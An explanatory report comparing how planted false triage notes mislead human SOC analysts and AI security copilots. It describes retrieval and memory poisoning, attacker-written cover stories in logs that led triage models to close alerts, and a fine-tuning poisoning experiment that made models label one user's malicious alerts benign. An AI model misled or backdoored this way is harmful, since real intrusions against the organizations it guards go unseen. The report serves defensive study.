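# Are planted triage notes more dangerous when a security copilot reads them than when a human analyst does?

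## What a triage note is and how to compare its danger

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks. Detection software sends the team an alert when activity matches a rule or strays from the usual pattern, such as a login at an odd hour or an unusually large copy of files to another machine. Triage is the first decision on whether to close the alert or escalate it to a colleague for a longer look. Closing an alert that a real attack caused, which is a wrongful closure, is a worse error than escalating a harmless one, which takes some of a colleague's time. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so the attack can carry on unseen.

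Most alerts do deserve to be closed, though. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of network alerts, about 115 million in total, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent were linked to a successful attack. Of the alerts from 2020 to 2022, at least 27 percent came from failed attacks, and about 49 percent were benign triggers.

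A benign trigger is an alert that fired correctly on activity that is legitimate in that organization. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, took the term from an incident responder, one of 21 practitioners they interviewed, and distinguished it from a false alarm, where the software fires with no security event behind it. In one of their examples, a rule correctly detects an outdated version of Java that the company has chosen to keep because an old system needs it.

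Telling a benign trigger from an attack requires local knowledge as well as the alert itself. At the supercomputing center, the most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test a defense and had never documented. Much of this tribal knowledge about what is normal stays in people's heads. A triage note is a written piece of it, stating that certain alerts are expected and that whoever sees them may close them. It may be in a wiki, a runbook (a document of standard procedures), an old ticket, or a copilot's memory.

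A copilot is a language-model system that helps with triage. It gets many of its notes by retrieval, an automatic search that adds stored text to the model's input when an alert arrives. The same note can now be read by both a human analyst and a copilot. A planted note is a false one written by an intruder, and it may lead either reader to ignore a real attack.

### An honest note and a planted one

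Suppose a company has a server, BK-02, that copies a great deal of data to a storage site every night. Detection software tends to object to this, because thieves also move large amounts of data at night. Elastic's *Spike in Remote File Transfers*, a published detection rule for a commercial monitoring product, comes with the advice that scheduled backups can set it off and that users should create exceptions for them. The supercomputing center kept a list of services with permission to move large data around the network. Some vendors supply the exception ready-made, as a suppression rule that hides matching alerts without anyone judging them; WitFoo's *Filter Rules* include one for backup transfers. A SOC that prefers to leave the judgment to the reader writes a note instead:

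> Alerts about large transfers from BK-02 between 01:00 and 04:00 are the nightly backup. Expected. OK to close.

This note is honest, and it saves someone half an hour each time the alert fires. The planted version differs only in the server it names, FS-07, which is a file server with no backup job. An intruder is copying customer records from it every night.

A reader can tell the two apart only by finding out whether a backup job runs on FS-07, which means checking the job schedule or asking the server's owner. Reading the text more closely can't settle it. Source skepticism is the reader's readiness to look beyond the text by asking who wrote the note and whether other evidence supports it.

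The honest note is also risky. If the intruder takes over BK-02 and sends data out through it during the backup window, the note's true statement about BK-02 can easily make the theft look routine. A planted note adds to this existing danger, so a fair measure should count only what it adds.

### Attacker text in logs, and poisoned training

An intruder can get text to a copilot without writing or altering a triage note. Logs record many things the intruder chooses, such as a program's name, a command line, or the reason given in an access request. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran a simulated corporate network in which an automated attacker wrote text into such fields, and some of that text led the triage model to close the alert. The successful text was mostly cover stories, which gave plausible innocent explanations for malicious activity. Instructions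 addressed to the model rarely had any effect.

The planted note about FS-07 is also a cover story, but the reader finds it among the team's own notes. Text in a log field, by contrast, comes with the intruder's activity, and Canale had told the model to treat every such field as untrusted. A note also applies to every alert within its scope while it is in effect, so the intruder doesn't need to write a new excuse each night.

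MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs attack techniques, has entries that apply when a copilot reads a planted note. *RAG Poisoning* covers false or misleading content that an attacker places in documents a system retrieves (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of retrieved text). The content doesn't need to include instructions to the model, and the same is true of *Retrieval Content Crafting*. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* is the closest entry for a note that an attacker gets into a copilot's memory.

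Poisoning a model's training data is less similar to planting a triage note. The attacker corrupts the examples the model learns from, and the falsehood ends up in its weights, where no one can read it. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to sort simple synthetic alerts into benign and malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts from a single user, "Alice", all labeled "benign", to a set of 1,000 correctly labeled alerts. Both models then labeled every malicious test alert from Alice benign. On ordinary alerts they scored 82.7 percent, compared with 17 to 18 percent before any tuning, so a team that looked only at the overall score would have thought the poisoned model was an improvement.

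That attack has no close counterpart for a human analyst, and deleting a wiki page does nothing against it. A planted note is ordinary text that either the copilot or the analyst can read and anyone with edit rights can delete, so we can compare its danger between the two readers.

### Copilots that advise and copilots that close

An advisory copilot recommends a verdict and a person decides. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes one in a security operations center, where an AI companion drafts the verdict and an analyst closes the ticket. The two disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the companion had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of these disagreements came from a clear error by the companion. The others were judgment calls, mostly about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation against a malicious signature.

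A triage agent can close alerts itself. In Canale's simplest set-up, a verdict of "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert and kept it out of the analysts' queue.

*TriFleetRCA* (2026), a paper on a system that diagnoses faults in server clusters, applies the same division to corrupted documents. In its threat model, the attacker edits a wiki, a runbook repository or another source the system draws documents from, without ever touching the machine that runs the language model. Harm then comes either through an engineer who follows the model's advice or through automation that acts on the output directly.

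An advisory copilot does not replace the analyst, so a planted note can influence both, and the analyst may see it only as a line in the copilot's summary. The clearest comparison is therefore between an analyst working alone and a triage agent working alone. An analyst working with an advisory copilot is a third case, and the danger there could be higher or lower than in both of the others.

### Whether it has ever happened

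As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a real intrusion in which the attacker planted a triage note, whether for a security copilot or a human analyst to read.

MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists more than 120 groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that tampered with defenders' tools. A number of them altered lists of exceptions, which is similar to planting a triage note. The malware QakBot can add its own programs to the list that Windows Defender skips. In a campaign called Cutting Edge, intruders edited the exclusion list of an integrity checker on Ivanti network devices. But software applies such lists mechanically, and none of the entry's examples is a false note for a reader to weigh.

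Intruders do get into the systems where teams keep their notes. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the US agencies and their foreign partners updated in July 2025, describes an extortion group that searches victims' SharePoint sites, checks Slack and Teams for discussion of the intrusion, and often joins the defenders' response calls. These activities involve only reading and listening, but an account that can read a team's wiki can often edit it too.

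The recorded attacks on copilots are demonstrations. PromptRiskDB's *RAG Poisoning*, a third-party copy of MITRE's entry, rates the technique as "demonstrated" and gives two case studies, both researcher exercises from August 2024. In one, researchers extracted private data from Slack's AI assistant. In the other, they planted false bank details for Microsoft 365 Copilot to pass on to a user. Neither involved a SOC. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a vendor overview and not a strong source, notes that none of the surveys and analyst reports it draws on gave a figure for how often data poisoning of any kind occurs.

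The closest match is a fictional training exercise, Nexus SecOps' *SC-012*, in which a contractor with edit rights adds false articles to a SOC's knowledge base. The team's copilot picks them up within minutes and then closes an alert about the intruders' server. That closure also depends on a hidden instruction in an email, so the false articles are not its only cause.

It is unclear how reassuring this lack of recorded cases should be. A planted note that works leaves behind a closed alert that looks like thousands of others. Investigators who reconstruct a theft months later have to explain the stolen data and the intruder's tools, and they may never ask why an analyst dismissed a particular alert. The lack of recorded cases therefore doesn't prove that nobody has tried, but it does mean that no one can answer the question by counting incidents.

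### Expected wrongful closures

The alternative is to break the path from note to harm into steps and ask how each reader does at each step. "More dangerous" then means that the note adds more wrongful closures on average:

W = N × q × b × (1 − c)

Here W is the expected number of wrongful closures that the note causes and no later check undoes. N is the number of attack alerts in the note's scope that arrive before someone removes the note; in the example, these are the alerts about the intruder's transfers from FS-07. q is the chance that the reader sees the note while handling one of these alerts, and b is how much seeing it raises the chance that the reader closes the alert. c is the chance that a later check reopens a wrongly closed alert, so 1 − c is the share of those closures that stand.

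Most of the difficulty is in b, which equals p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the chance that the reader closes an attack alert with the note in view and p₀ is the chance that the same reader closes the same alert with no note. It is easy to mistake p₁ for b. If an experimenter plants a note and a copilot closes 60 percent of the attack alerts, the experimenter can't attribute all of those closures to the note, because the copilot may have closed some of them without it.

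p₀ is not small, because both people and copilots close or ignore real alerts even without a planted note. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, when new detection software caught the malware and the SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where no one acted on it. In one of Canale's simulations, with no attacker text, the model Gemini 4 closed 21 of 59 alerts that showed an attack, and a cheaper model closed 31. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organizing a language-model agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and the agents missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts. Their own more elaborate design, in which separate agents challenge and judge each verdict, missed 3.1 percent. Nearly all of the attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, so the percentages may not carry over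 to alerts about nightly transfers, but they show how much p₀ can change with the copilot's design while the underlying model stays the same.

Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoning experiment concerns training, not notes, but it illustrates the effect of the subtraction. Both poisoned models let through 100 percent of Alice's malicious alerts. But the Llama model tuned on clean data already let through 20 percent, and the clean Qwen model 71 percent. The poisoning therefore added 80 percentage points for Llama and 29 for Qwen.

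Since no chance can exceed 1, b can never be larger than 1 − p₀. If an agent already misses 70 percent of attack alerts, a planted note can add at most about 0.3, but if it misses only 3 percent, the note can add up to 0.97. A careless reader can therefore look safe. W measures only the danger of the note, not how good the reader is, so a SOC choosing between readers also has to look at p₀.

W also counts alerts, not attacks. Ten nights of copying from FS-07 may produce ten alerts about a single theft, and an attack can still be detected after one alert is closed if it has set off another. Canale counts alerts and attacks separately. In the pipeline with the most safeguards, tested over three simulated periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but every attack behind them still had at least one other alert open. In three further periods, the model closed every alert for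 four attacks. Cases where a remaining alert leads an analyst back to the closed one belong in c.

The formula uses averages, which hide variation over time and between planted notes. An analyst who has learned that FS-07 "is the backup" does not need to see the note again, so q for a person is not the same on the first night and the tenth. Wrongful closures may also come in clumps. A W of 1.35 could mean one or two nearly every time someone plants a note, or ten on rare occasions and none otherwise.

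A worked example shows how the terms trade off. All the values in it are invented.

| | Human analyst | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| N, attack alerts in scope | 10 | 10 |
| q, chance of seeing the note | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| b, added chance of closure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| c, chance that a check reopens the alert | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| W, expected wrongful closures | 1.35 | 1.33 |

The analyst in this example rarely sees the note but tends to believe it, and hardly anyone reviews the closed alert. The copilot receives the note almost every time, gives it less weight, and works under somewhat better checks. Its reach is more than three times the analyst's, yet the note is equally dangerous in both cases, so greater reach need not mean greater danger.

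The comparison is sensitive to its inputs. With the copilot's other values fixed, raising b from 0.2 to 0.3 increases its W to about 2.0, and lowering b to 0.1 reduces it to about 0.67. The comparison also assumes that N is equal under both arrangements. If people spotted and removed a false note sooner under one of them, that difference alone could determine which is more dangerous.

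## How human analysts use notes to dismiss alerts

Suppose the alert about FS-07 reaches a human analyst at two in the morning. The analyst reads what triggered it, then checks local context, such as what FS-07 is for, who owns it and whether it normally sends data out at night. If the logs don't explain the alert, the analyst may open a playbook (the team's written procedure for a type of alert), search the wiki, or ask whoever else is on shift before closing the alert or escalating it.

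A planted note can mislead an analyst who reads it in the playbook or the wiki. It can also mislead an analyst who never reads it, if a colleague who read it last week says that FS-07 is just the backup. An analyst may also remember the conclusion and forget that it came from a note. But analysts handle many alerts without checking the wiki, and in those cases the note has no direct effect.

### What analysts look up

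Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, recorded these steps at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. Five junior analysts, all interns with about three months' experience, thought aloud while they investigated real alerts from the SOC. The researchers mixed in alerts from ten replayed attacks. The analysts carried out 400 investigations, with a median of only four actions per investigation.

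In 97 percent of the investigations, the analysts gathered information about the internal machine and its behavior. They considered related alerts in 48 percent, often from memory, remarking that they saw this kind of alert all the time. Analysts searched the records only once to see how often an alert had fired before.

Analysts often dismissed an alert because of a single detail. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, the analyst cited a "404" response, which means the requested web page didn't exist, as a direct reason to close the alert. One analyst began investigating a scan alert by checking whether the target had replied, hoping to find a failed connection and move on. Most of these shortcuts are sensible, and the analysts slowed down for the replayed attacks, where the median number of actions rose to eight. A good cover story makes a serious alert look routine, so analysts are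 less likely to slow down for it.

Written notes seem to have played a small part. Kersten and colleagues classified each piece of information as coming from the SOC's central alert console, the analyst's memory, or an outside tool. A wiki page would presumably count as an outside tool. In 25 of the 400 investigations, the analysts used outside tools to learn about the internal machine, and in 30 they used them to judge whether the alert was relevant. Even if all of these were wiki visits, which is unlikely, the analysts would have consulted a wiki in at most 14 percent of investigations.

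The worked example in the previous section gave the human analyst a 0.3 chance of seeing the note. That may be too high for a note on a wiki page, and it is probably too low for one that the console displays next to the alert. Five interns at one SOC also can't represent the whole profession, and more experienced analysts might just as plausibly read less documentation as more.

### Playbooks, colleagues and memory

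In an earlier and broader study, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21, who worked in seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 55 percent said they relied on tacit knowledge and experience more than half the time. Asked how they worked through alerts, 58 percent said they went by their awareness of regular network activity, and 47 percent by the severity rating the software assigned.

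Some kinds of SOC depend on written notes more than others. A company that monitors many customers' networks needs playbooks because each customer has its own requirements. An in-house team watches one network and can manage with less documentation. One security chief described a small room where an analyst with a doubt turns around and asks the SOC manager, who sits a meter away. A planted note would therefore probably reach more readers at a monitoring company. In the small room, it would work only if the manager, or someone the manager listens to, believed it.

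Playbooks also go out of date. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) points to known problems with updates and maintenance, and to playbooks so generic that analysts use them less than their writers intended. An intruder who plants a line in a neglected playbook will reach fewer analysts, but whoever maintains the playbook is also less likely to spot the line.

In the best-known remark from the interviews, a lead analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", but added that the team still had to look at them. The figure is one person's estimate, not a measurement. When Alahmadi and colleagues pressed their interviewees on what they meant by a false positive, most such alerts turned out to be benign triggers, so the figure doesn't mean that the detection software was wrong 99 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues also counted many benign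 triggers at the supercomputing center, though these made up only about half of the alerts.

Triage notes exist because of benign triggers. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes a table from a database. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off, since it also catches real attacks. The alert doesn't mention the furniture, so a new analyst has to learn about it from a colleague or a note.

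### Alert volume and fatigue

More recent figures suggest that analysts have very little time for any of this. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that a large organization gets more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace, and that in many organizations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The last two figures need some caution. SANS Institute, the training organization that published the paper, discloses that a vendor, TandemTrace, sponsored it. Fuchs credits the figures to the institute's 2025 survey, but neither appears in the published survey report, Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*.

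According to Crowley, a typical SOC has about ten full-time staff. If all ten worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing but triage, they would have 80 hours a day for 3,000 alerts, or a little over a minute and a half for each. Software closes or groups many alerts before a person sees them, so analysts have more time per alert than this, but probably still not enough to research where a note came from.

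SANS Institute (2026) announced the following year's survey of 444 practitioners and summarized their main complaint as too many disconnected alerts and too little shared context to act on. A team with those problems has good reason to welcome a note that explains an alert.

Alahmadi and colleagues describe how tedious checking leads to what they call alarm burnout and eventually to desensitization. They also cite earlier research on SOCs that judge staff by the number of tickets they close. This fatigue probably makes analysts less inclined to question a convenient note. It also makes them less likely to open the wiki at all, and an intruder doesn't need a planted note for an alert that nobody investigates. A badly overloaded SOC may therefore be in less danger from planted notes than a moderately busy one, but only because it already misses so many attacks.

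### Right decisions with wrong reasons

An analyst who does read the note might still notice that the reason it gives is false. But that requires some idea of the true reason, which analysts often seem to lack even when they reach the right decision.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six cases drawn from that SOC's own recent alerts. Four were harmless and two came from real threats. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes for the whole set, but they couldn't talk to each other or use AI. For each case, they had to judge whether the alarm was true or false and write down why.

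They got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83 percent). They gave 57 explanations for those correct decisions, and only 22 of these (39 percent) gave the actual cause.

In one case, developers' machines had made outbound connections that a special firewall rule allowed, so the alert was harmless for a purely local reason. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one of them could explain why. Some of the others confirmed that the activity had simply felt normal. If a planted wiki page had falsely blamed the connections on a software update, an analyst who felt that the traffic was normal but didn't know about the firewall rule would have had no true explanation to compare it with.

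The analysts did much better on a scheduled vulnerability scan, in which one of the SOC's own machines probes the network for weaknesses. All 12 made the right decision, and eight gave the correct cause, drawing on the asset database, which listed the machine as a scanner. So an analyst can find the true reason when it is clear from an independent record. Analysts could have checked a false note about that machine against the database.

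Experience and confidence predicted performance poorly. One participant with more than ten years in IT produced some of the weakest reasoning. Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database. The best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the database, which is the practice most likely to expose a planted note.

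These results have several limitations. Moosmann and colleagues graded strictly, counting "everything is normal" as a wrong explanation, and they accept that some analysts may have known the cause but expressed it badly. The ban on talking also kept analysts from consulting colleagues. Most importantly, the exercise contained no planted notes, so it gives no value for b, the added chance of closure. An analyst who goes by feel might even resist a planted note if a large transfer at night feels wrong, whatever is written in the wiki.

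The exercise gives a rough value for p₀, the chance of closing a real attack alert with no note involved. Of the 24 judgments on the two real threats, 19 were correct, four were wrong and one was blank, an error rate of about 17 percent. The SOC's analysts knew that researchers would grade them. Security software had already blocked both threats, which may have made the alerts look less urgent than a theft in progress would.

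### The 3CX alerts of March 2023

People explained away a true alert in the well-documented case of 3CX, a company whose desktop phone app had a very large number of business users. Intruders got malicious code into the app, and it reached customers in updates that carried the company's genuine digital signature.

SentinelOne, which sells software that watches for suspicious behavior on computers, began to see a spike in detections of 3CX's app on March 22, according to its own account, republished in IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator*. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other security products were flagging the app too, according to Creative Collaboration's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action* (2023), a repost of an Ars Technica report. Kowatek's reworded version of that report, which has the same title, describes a user who soon decided that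 SentinelOne's detection was a mistake and created exceptions so that the app could run. More customers reported the same alerts over the next few days.

The following Tuesday, March 28, one user raised the possibility of a supply chain attack, in which intruders reach victims through a trusted supplier. A member of 3CX's support team joined the discussion minutes later. In one forum thread, support staff labeled the alert a potential false positive, according to Proteus Cyber's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (2023).

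Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, later denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) summarizes his statement to The Register, in which he said the team had run the app through VirusTotal, a service that checks a file against many antivirus products. The result was clean, so the team treated SentinelOne's alert as a false positive. A second check a few days later gave the same result. On March 29, security researchers published reports of the compromise, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relayed their finding that intruders were already working by hand inside some victims' systems. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* warned that the malware also collected passwords stored in browsers.

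The forum posts calling the alert a false positive were sincere, but they could serve the same purpose as a planted note, since a worried customer who searched for the alert would find an innocent explanation. People did check the alert. 3CX relied on a file scan, which couldn't settle the question because a clean result reveals little about how a program behaves once it is running. Customers asked 3CX, the app's maker, and got an honest but wrong answer.

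The user who created exceptions went further than someone who closes a single alert, because an exception keeps later alerts from appearing. In its analysis of the malware, Elastic told customers not to create exceptions for these alerts. The number of SOCs that dismissed the alerts is unknown. The evidence is mostly forum posts, press reports and statements by the companies involved, and the forum posters weren't necessarily SOC analysts.

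### A triage note in the emergency room

Medicine has much more data on how a short note affects its reader. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had a history of heart failure and had come in short of breath. Heart failure can cause that symptom, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors need to find quickly.

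Ly and colleagues studied whether doctors were less likely to test for a clot when the triage note mentioned heart failure. A triage nurse typed a brief reason for the visit before the doctor saw the patient, and 4.1 percent of these entries mentioned heart failure. The researchers adjusted for the patient's age, medical history and other risk factors, and compared visits handled by the same doctor.

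Doctors tested for a clot in 8.8 percent of visits where the entry mentioned heart failure and 13.4 percent where it didn't. That is a difference of 4.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 5.7), or about a third less testing. When the entry mentioned heart failure and doctors did test, they began 15.5 minutes later on average. Yet about the same share of patients in both groups had a clot diagnosed within 30 days, at 1.2 and 1.1 percent, so the mention of heart failure doesn't seem to have been a good reason to test less.

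Doctors also found clots during the visit itself less often when the note included the mention, in 0.08 percent of visits against 0.23 percent after adjustment. This result is less reliable than the testing figures because the group with the mention contained roughly 4,400 visits, and its unadjusted rate of 0.05 percent amounts to about two patients.

The hospital cases closely resemble work in a SOC in that a colleague writes a few words before the expert arrives, and the expert then looks less hard for the dangerous alternative. But the nurse's entry was true, since all of these patients had heart failure, and it gave no advice. A planted note is false and says outright that the alert can be closed. That could make it more influential, or it could make a careful reader suspicious, and the hospital data can't show which.

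The study was also observational. Patients who blamed their heart may have told both the nurse and the doctor, so the doctor may have been responding to the patient rather than the entry. Ly and Song (2023) agreed in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, after comments from their critics Aberegg and Graham, that controlled experiments would be useful. An experiment on how planted notes affect human analysts would be fairly easy to design, but none appears to have been published.

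### What protects a human reader, and how often

The analyst looking at the FS-07 alert has some defenses that don't depend on the text of the note. The simplest is to ask the person who supposedly wrote it. An intruder who edits the wiki through a stolen account leaves a real colleague's name on the page, and that colleague will say they never wrote it. This works best in a small in-house team, and less well at night or for an old note whose author has left. Crowley found that the most common tenure in a SOC is three to five years.

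Analysts may also know what has changed on the network lately, and so find it strange that nobody mentioned a new backup job. But real changes often go unannounced too. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a surge in the small test messages that computers use to check whether others are reachable. The networking team sat next to the SOC but had no idea what was causing the surge. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. In the survey, 15 of the 20 practitioners agreed that keeping up with changing configurations was difficult but necessary. A team used to such changes would see an unexplained backup on FS-07 as another one that nobody had told them about.

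Spotting a planted note by its oddness is harder than it sounds, for a similar reason. The true explanation of a benign trigger can be very odd, as the drop table was, and a planted note about a nightly backup would sound more ordinary than some true notes.

Still, the interviews include a good example of the right behavior. Analysts at one SOC saw many connections from a customer to another company, checked whether the two did business, and learned that the customer had recently bought the other company. Monitoring companies have a further safeguard because their analysts are afraid of missing something and tend to pass a lot of alarms on to the customer. Someone at the customer may then know, or check, whether FS-07 has a backup job.

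Nobody appears to have measured how often tired analysts do any of this. In 400 investigations, analysts searched for an alert's history only once, which suggests that they seldom look into an alert's background without a prompt. Researchers were watching them as part of an experiment, which, if anything, should have made them more careful than usual.

Prompts do seem to help. In the 2023 experiment, Kersten and colleagues gave some of their ten analysts a four-stage process: check whether the alert is relevant, look for related alerts, establish the context of the internal machine, and look for evidence of an attack. The analysts who followed it had about 2.5 times the odds of an accurate assessment. For the later field study, Kersten and colleagues built the stages into the alert console, with ready-made searches for things like an alert's history. Four new analysts used it for 36 investigations.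 They considered related alerts in 89 percent of them, up from 48 percent, and rarely dismissed an alert based on one finding. They also needed fewer actions on the attack alerts than the first group had.

However, none of the four stages includes a check on who supplied the context. An analyst could complete all four carefully and still take the explanation for FS-07 from the planted note.

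## How copilots get notes and apply them

A copilot works from the alert, the records its tools can search, and whatever text the surrounding software adds to the model's input. It can't ask the SOC manager about an odd alert. If none of this material includes the fact that BK-02 runs the nightly backup, the model has to judge a large transfer at two in the morning from the logs alone.

### How far the logs go

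ALERT-BENCH, the October 2026 benchmark that measured the agents' high miss rates described earlier, tests that kind of judgment. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a working alert console. An agent received one alert at a time, along with search tools, and had to decide what to look up before escalating or dismissing it. The agent had no wiki, runbook or notes from past cases.

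All five approaches used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Direct-Prompt ran up to three searches and answered in one pass. ReAct used each result to guide the next search. Self-Consistency ran ReAct three times and took the majority verdict. Self-Refine reviewed and revised its own verdict. Chain-of-Verification wrote questions to check its verdict and answered them before revising it.

The simplest approach, Direct-Prompt, missed the fewest attacks. Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The agents also tended to treat an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless, though it may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. When ReAct's searches found nothing, it dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts, compared with 30.3 percent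 when at least one search returned a record.

AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' own, more accurate design, has a stricter rule for closing an alert. It needs either positive evidence that the activity is harmless or a reasonably complete investigation. The rule is sensible, but a planted note is written to look like such evidence.

Without any local notes, the agents dismissed most of the harmless alerts, with all five approaches dismissing 879 of the 1,022. Many of these came from successful mail logins and routine encrypted connections, which look ordinary on almost any network. BK-02's transfer is also harmless but harder to dismiss, because a backup or a theft could produce the same log entries.

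Three of the benchmark's 225 attack alerts illustrate this problem. For each, harmless activity had produced a log line that was identical except for its time and process number, and AIDA missed all three. Tsegai and colleagues accept that some events stay ambiguous until information from the organization shows whether anyone expected them. They suggest connecting the agent to records of account roles, machine purposes, approved maintenance and recent changes.

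Elastic's security team did something similar with its own copilot. The team gave it the written guide for each detection rule, staff data such as who had just joined or was about to leave, and analysts' reasons for closing earlier cases. Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts rose from 60 to 92 percent without a change of model. The size of the gain is uncertain because a verdict counted as correct if it matched the analyst's own reason for closing the case, and analysts can now accept the copilot's verdict with one click. Some of the agreement may therefore come from analysts going along with the copilot. This affects the 92 percent more than the 60, because analysts mostly ignored the copilot's summaries before the change.

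SOCs also have to keep local knowledge up to date. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on a triage system from Baidu and East China Normal University, attributes the failures of fixed prompts and rules to fast-changing business context, asset priorities and local norms for closing alerts. It proposes to keep revising the agent's written instructions using analysts' real decisions. If nobody updates a copilot after a new backup job is added, it will escalate that job every night, so SOCs have a good reason to make it easy to add notes.

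### Retrieval, from a wiki page to the model

Suppose the company connects its wiki to the copilot. A connector copies the pages into an index, often as short passages, and a language model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an alert fires, software turns it into a query, such as "large transfer from FS-07 at 02:10", converts that into numbers too, and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. Only the top few passages go into the copilot's input, along with the logs.

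The planted note about FS-07 should rank high because it describes this kind of alert. The genuine note about BK-02 should also rank high, since it differs only in the server's name, and a search by meaning can fail to tell such names apart. Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base*, the documentation for an assistant that Elastic has since deprecated, recommends ordinary text search for specific values such as usernames, and search by meaning for long passages. A system that relies only on meaning may give the model the wrong server's note, or rank the right one just below the cutoff.

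The note on the wiki has an author, a date and an edit history, which a suspicious analyst could look up. The edit history is likely to be lost first, because a connector may copy only a page's current text. Splitting the page into passages can then separate the note from a name and date at the top.

Whatever survives reaches the model only if it is in a field that the software sends. In Elastic's assistant, an administrator could list these "output fields". If the list contained only the note's text, the author and date stayed in the index. If the list was empty, the assistant sent every field. The model may therefore receive the sentence about FS-07 with full details of its origin or with none, depending on how the administrator set up the assistant.

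Copilots can take notes from informal sources as well as carefully maintained wikis. Elastic's *Use AI Assistant's Knowledge Base to improve response quality* suggests adding on-call schedules, playbooks stored on GitHub, and Slack messages about ongoing incidents. Chat channels are convenient sources because people use them to discuss what is normal this week. But almost any member can write in them, and the Scattered Spider intruders were already reading their victims' Slack and Teams messages.

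Citations can restore some of the lost information by linking an answer to its source, but they are of little use if analysts don't open them, and not every product has them. According to Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant*, the assistant's successor, Agent Builder, supports citations only partly at best. It also has no Knowledge Base, so teams that switch have to supply their local notes another way.

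### Memory, from a correction to a lesson

In the memory route, the note starts as an analyst's correction. The copilot flags BK-02's transfer as suspicious, and an analyst changes the verdict to benign and comments that it is the nightly backup. Software turns the comment into a lesson and stores it. When a similar alert arrives, the lesson goes into the model's input.

An intruder who controls an analyst's account might submit a false correction about FS-07. An intruder without that access can plant a claim on a wiki page, and the claim can get into the copilot's memory if an analyst reads it, believes it, and corrects the copilot in good faith. The resulting lesson has an honest colleague's name and a recent date on it. The record may not include the wiki page or its edit history, which might have exposed the intruder. Asking the colleague whether they wrote the lesson doesn't help, because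 the colleague did write it.

The rewriting can lose information too. An analyst might write, "Looks like the backup, according to the wiki, but I haven't checked with the server team." If this is shortened to "Transfers from FS-07 are backups," the lesson omits the source and the analyst's uncertainty.

A Microsoft (2026) post on AI memory describes a more general danger. Without memory, an attacker has to succeed within a single prompt, but memory lets the attacker prepare in one place and cause harm later in another. By then, defenses are often weaker and the cause is harder for investigators to trace. With a false lesson about FS-07, the correction and the theft could be weeks apart.

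### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which runs inside its Defender product, shows how one vendor handles lessons. It was first built for emails that staff report as phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or install malware). It now also covers some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, but these additions are still in preview.

The agent runs automatically when a supported alert arrives. According to Microsoft, if the agent judges the alert a false alarm, it marks it as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the alert malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Most alerts end up resolved. In the launch post, *Announcing Public Preview*, cristinadagamah (2025) puts false positives at more than 90 percent of reported emails in most organizations. This is a vendor's figure and the post gives no data for it, but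 it is consistent with the analysts' complaints in the previous section.

An analyst who disagrees with a verdict can change it and type a reason. By default, the reason goes only into an audit record. To teach the agent, the analyst must select a separate option, and can then preview the lesson the software made from the comment. The software checks whether the feedback is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. If the analyst saves the lesson, the agent applies it to similar emails as "supporting evidence", so a lesson is meant to inform the verdict without settling it.

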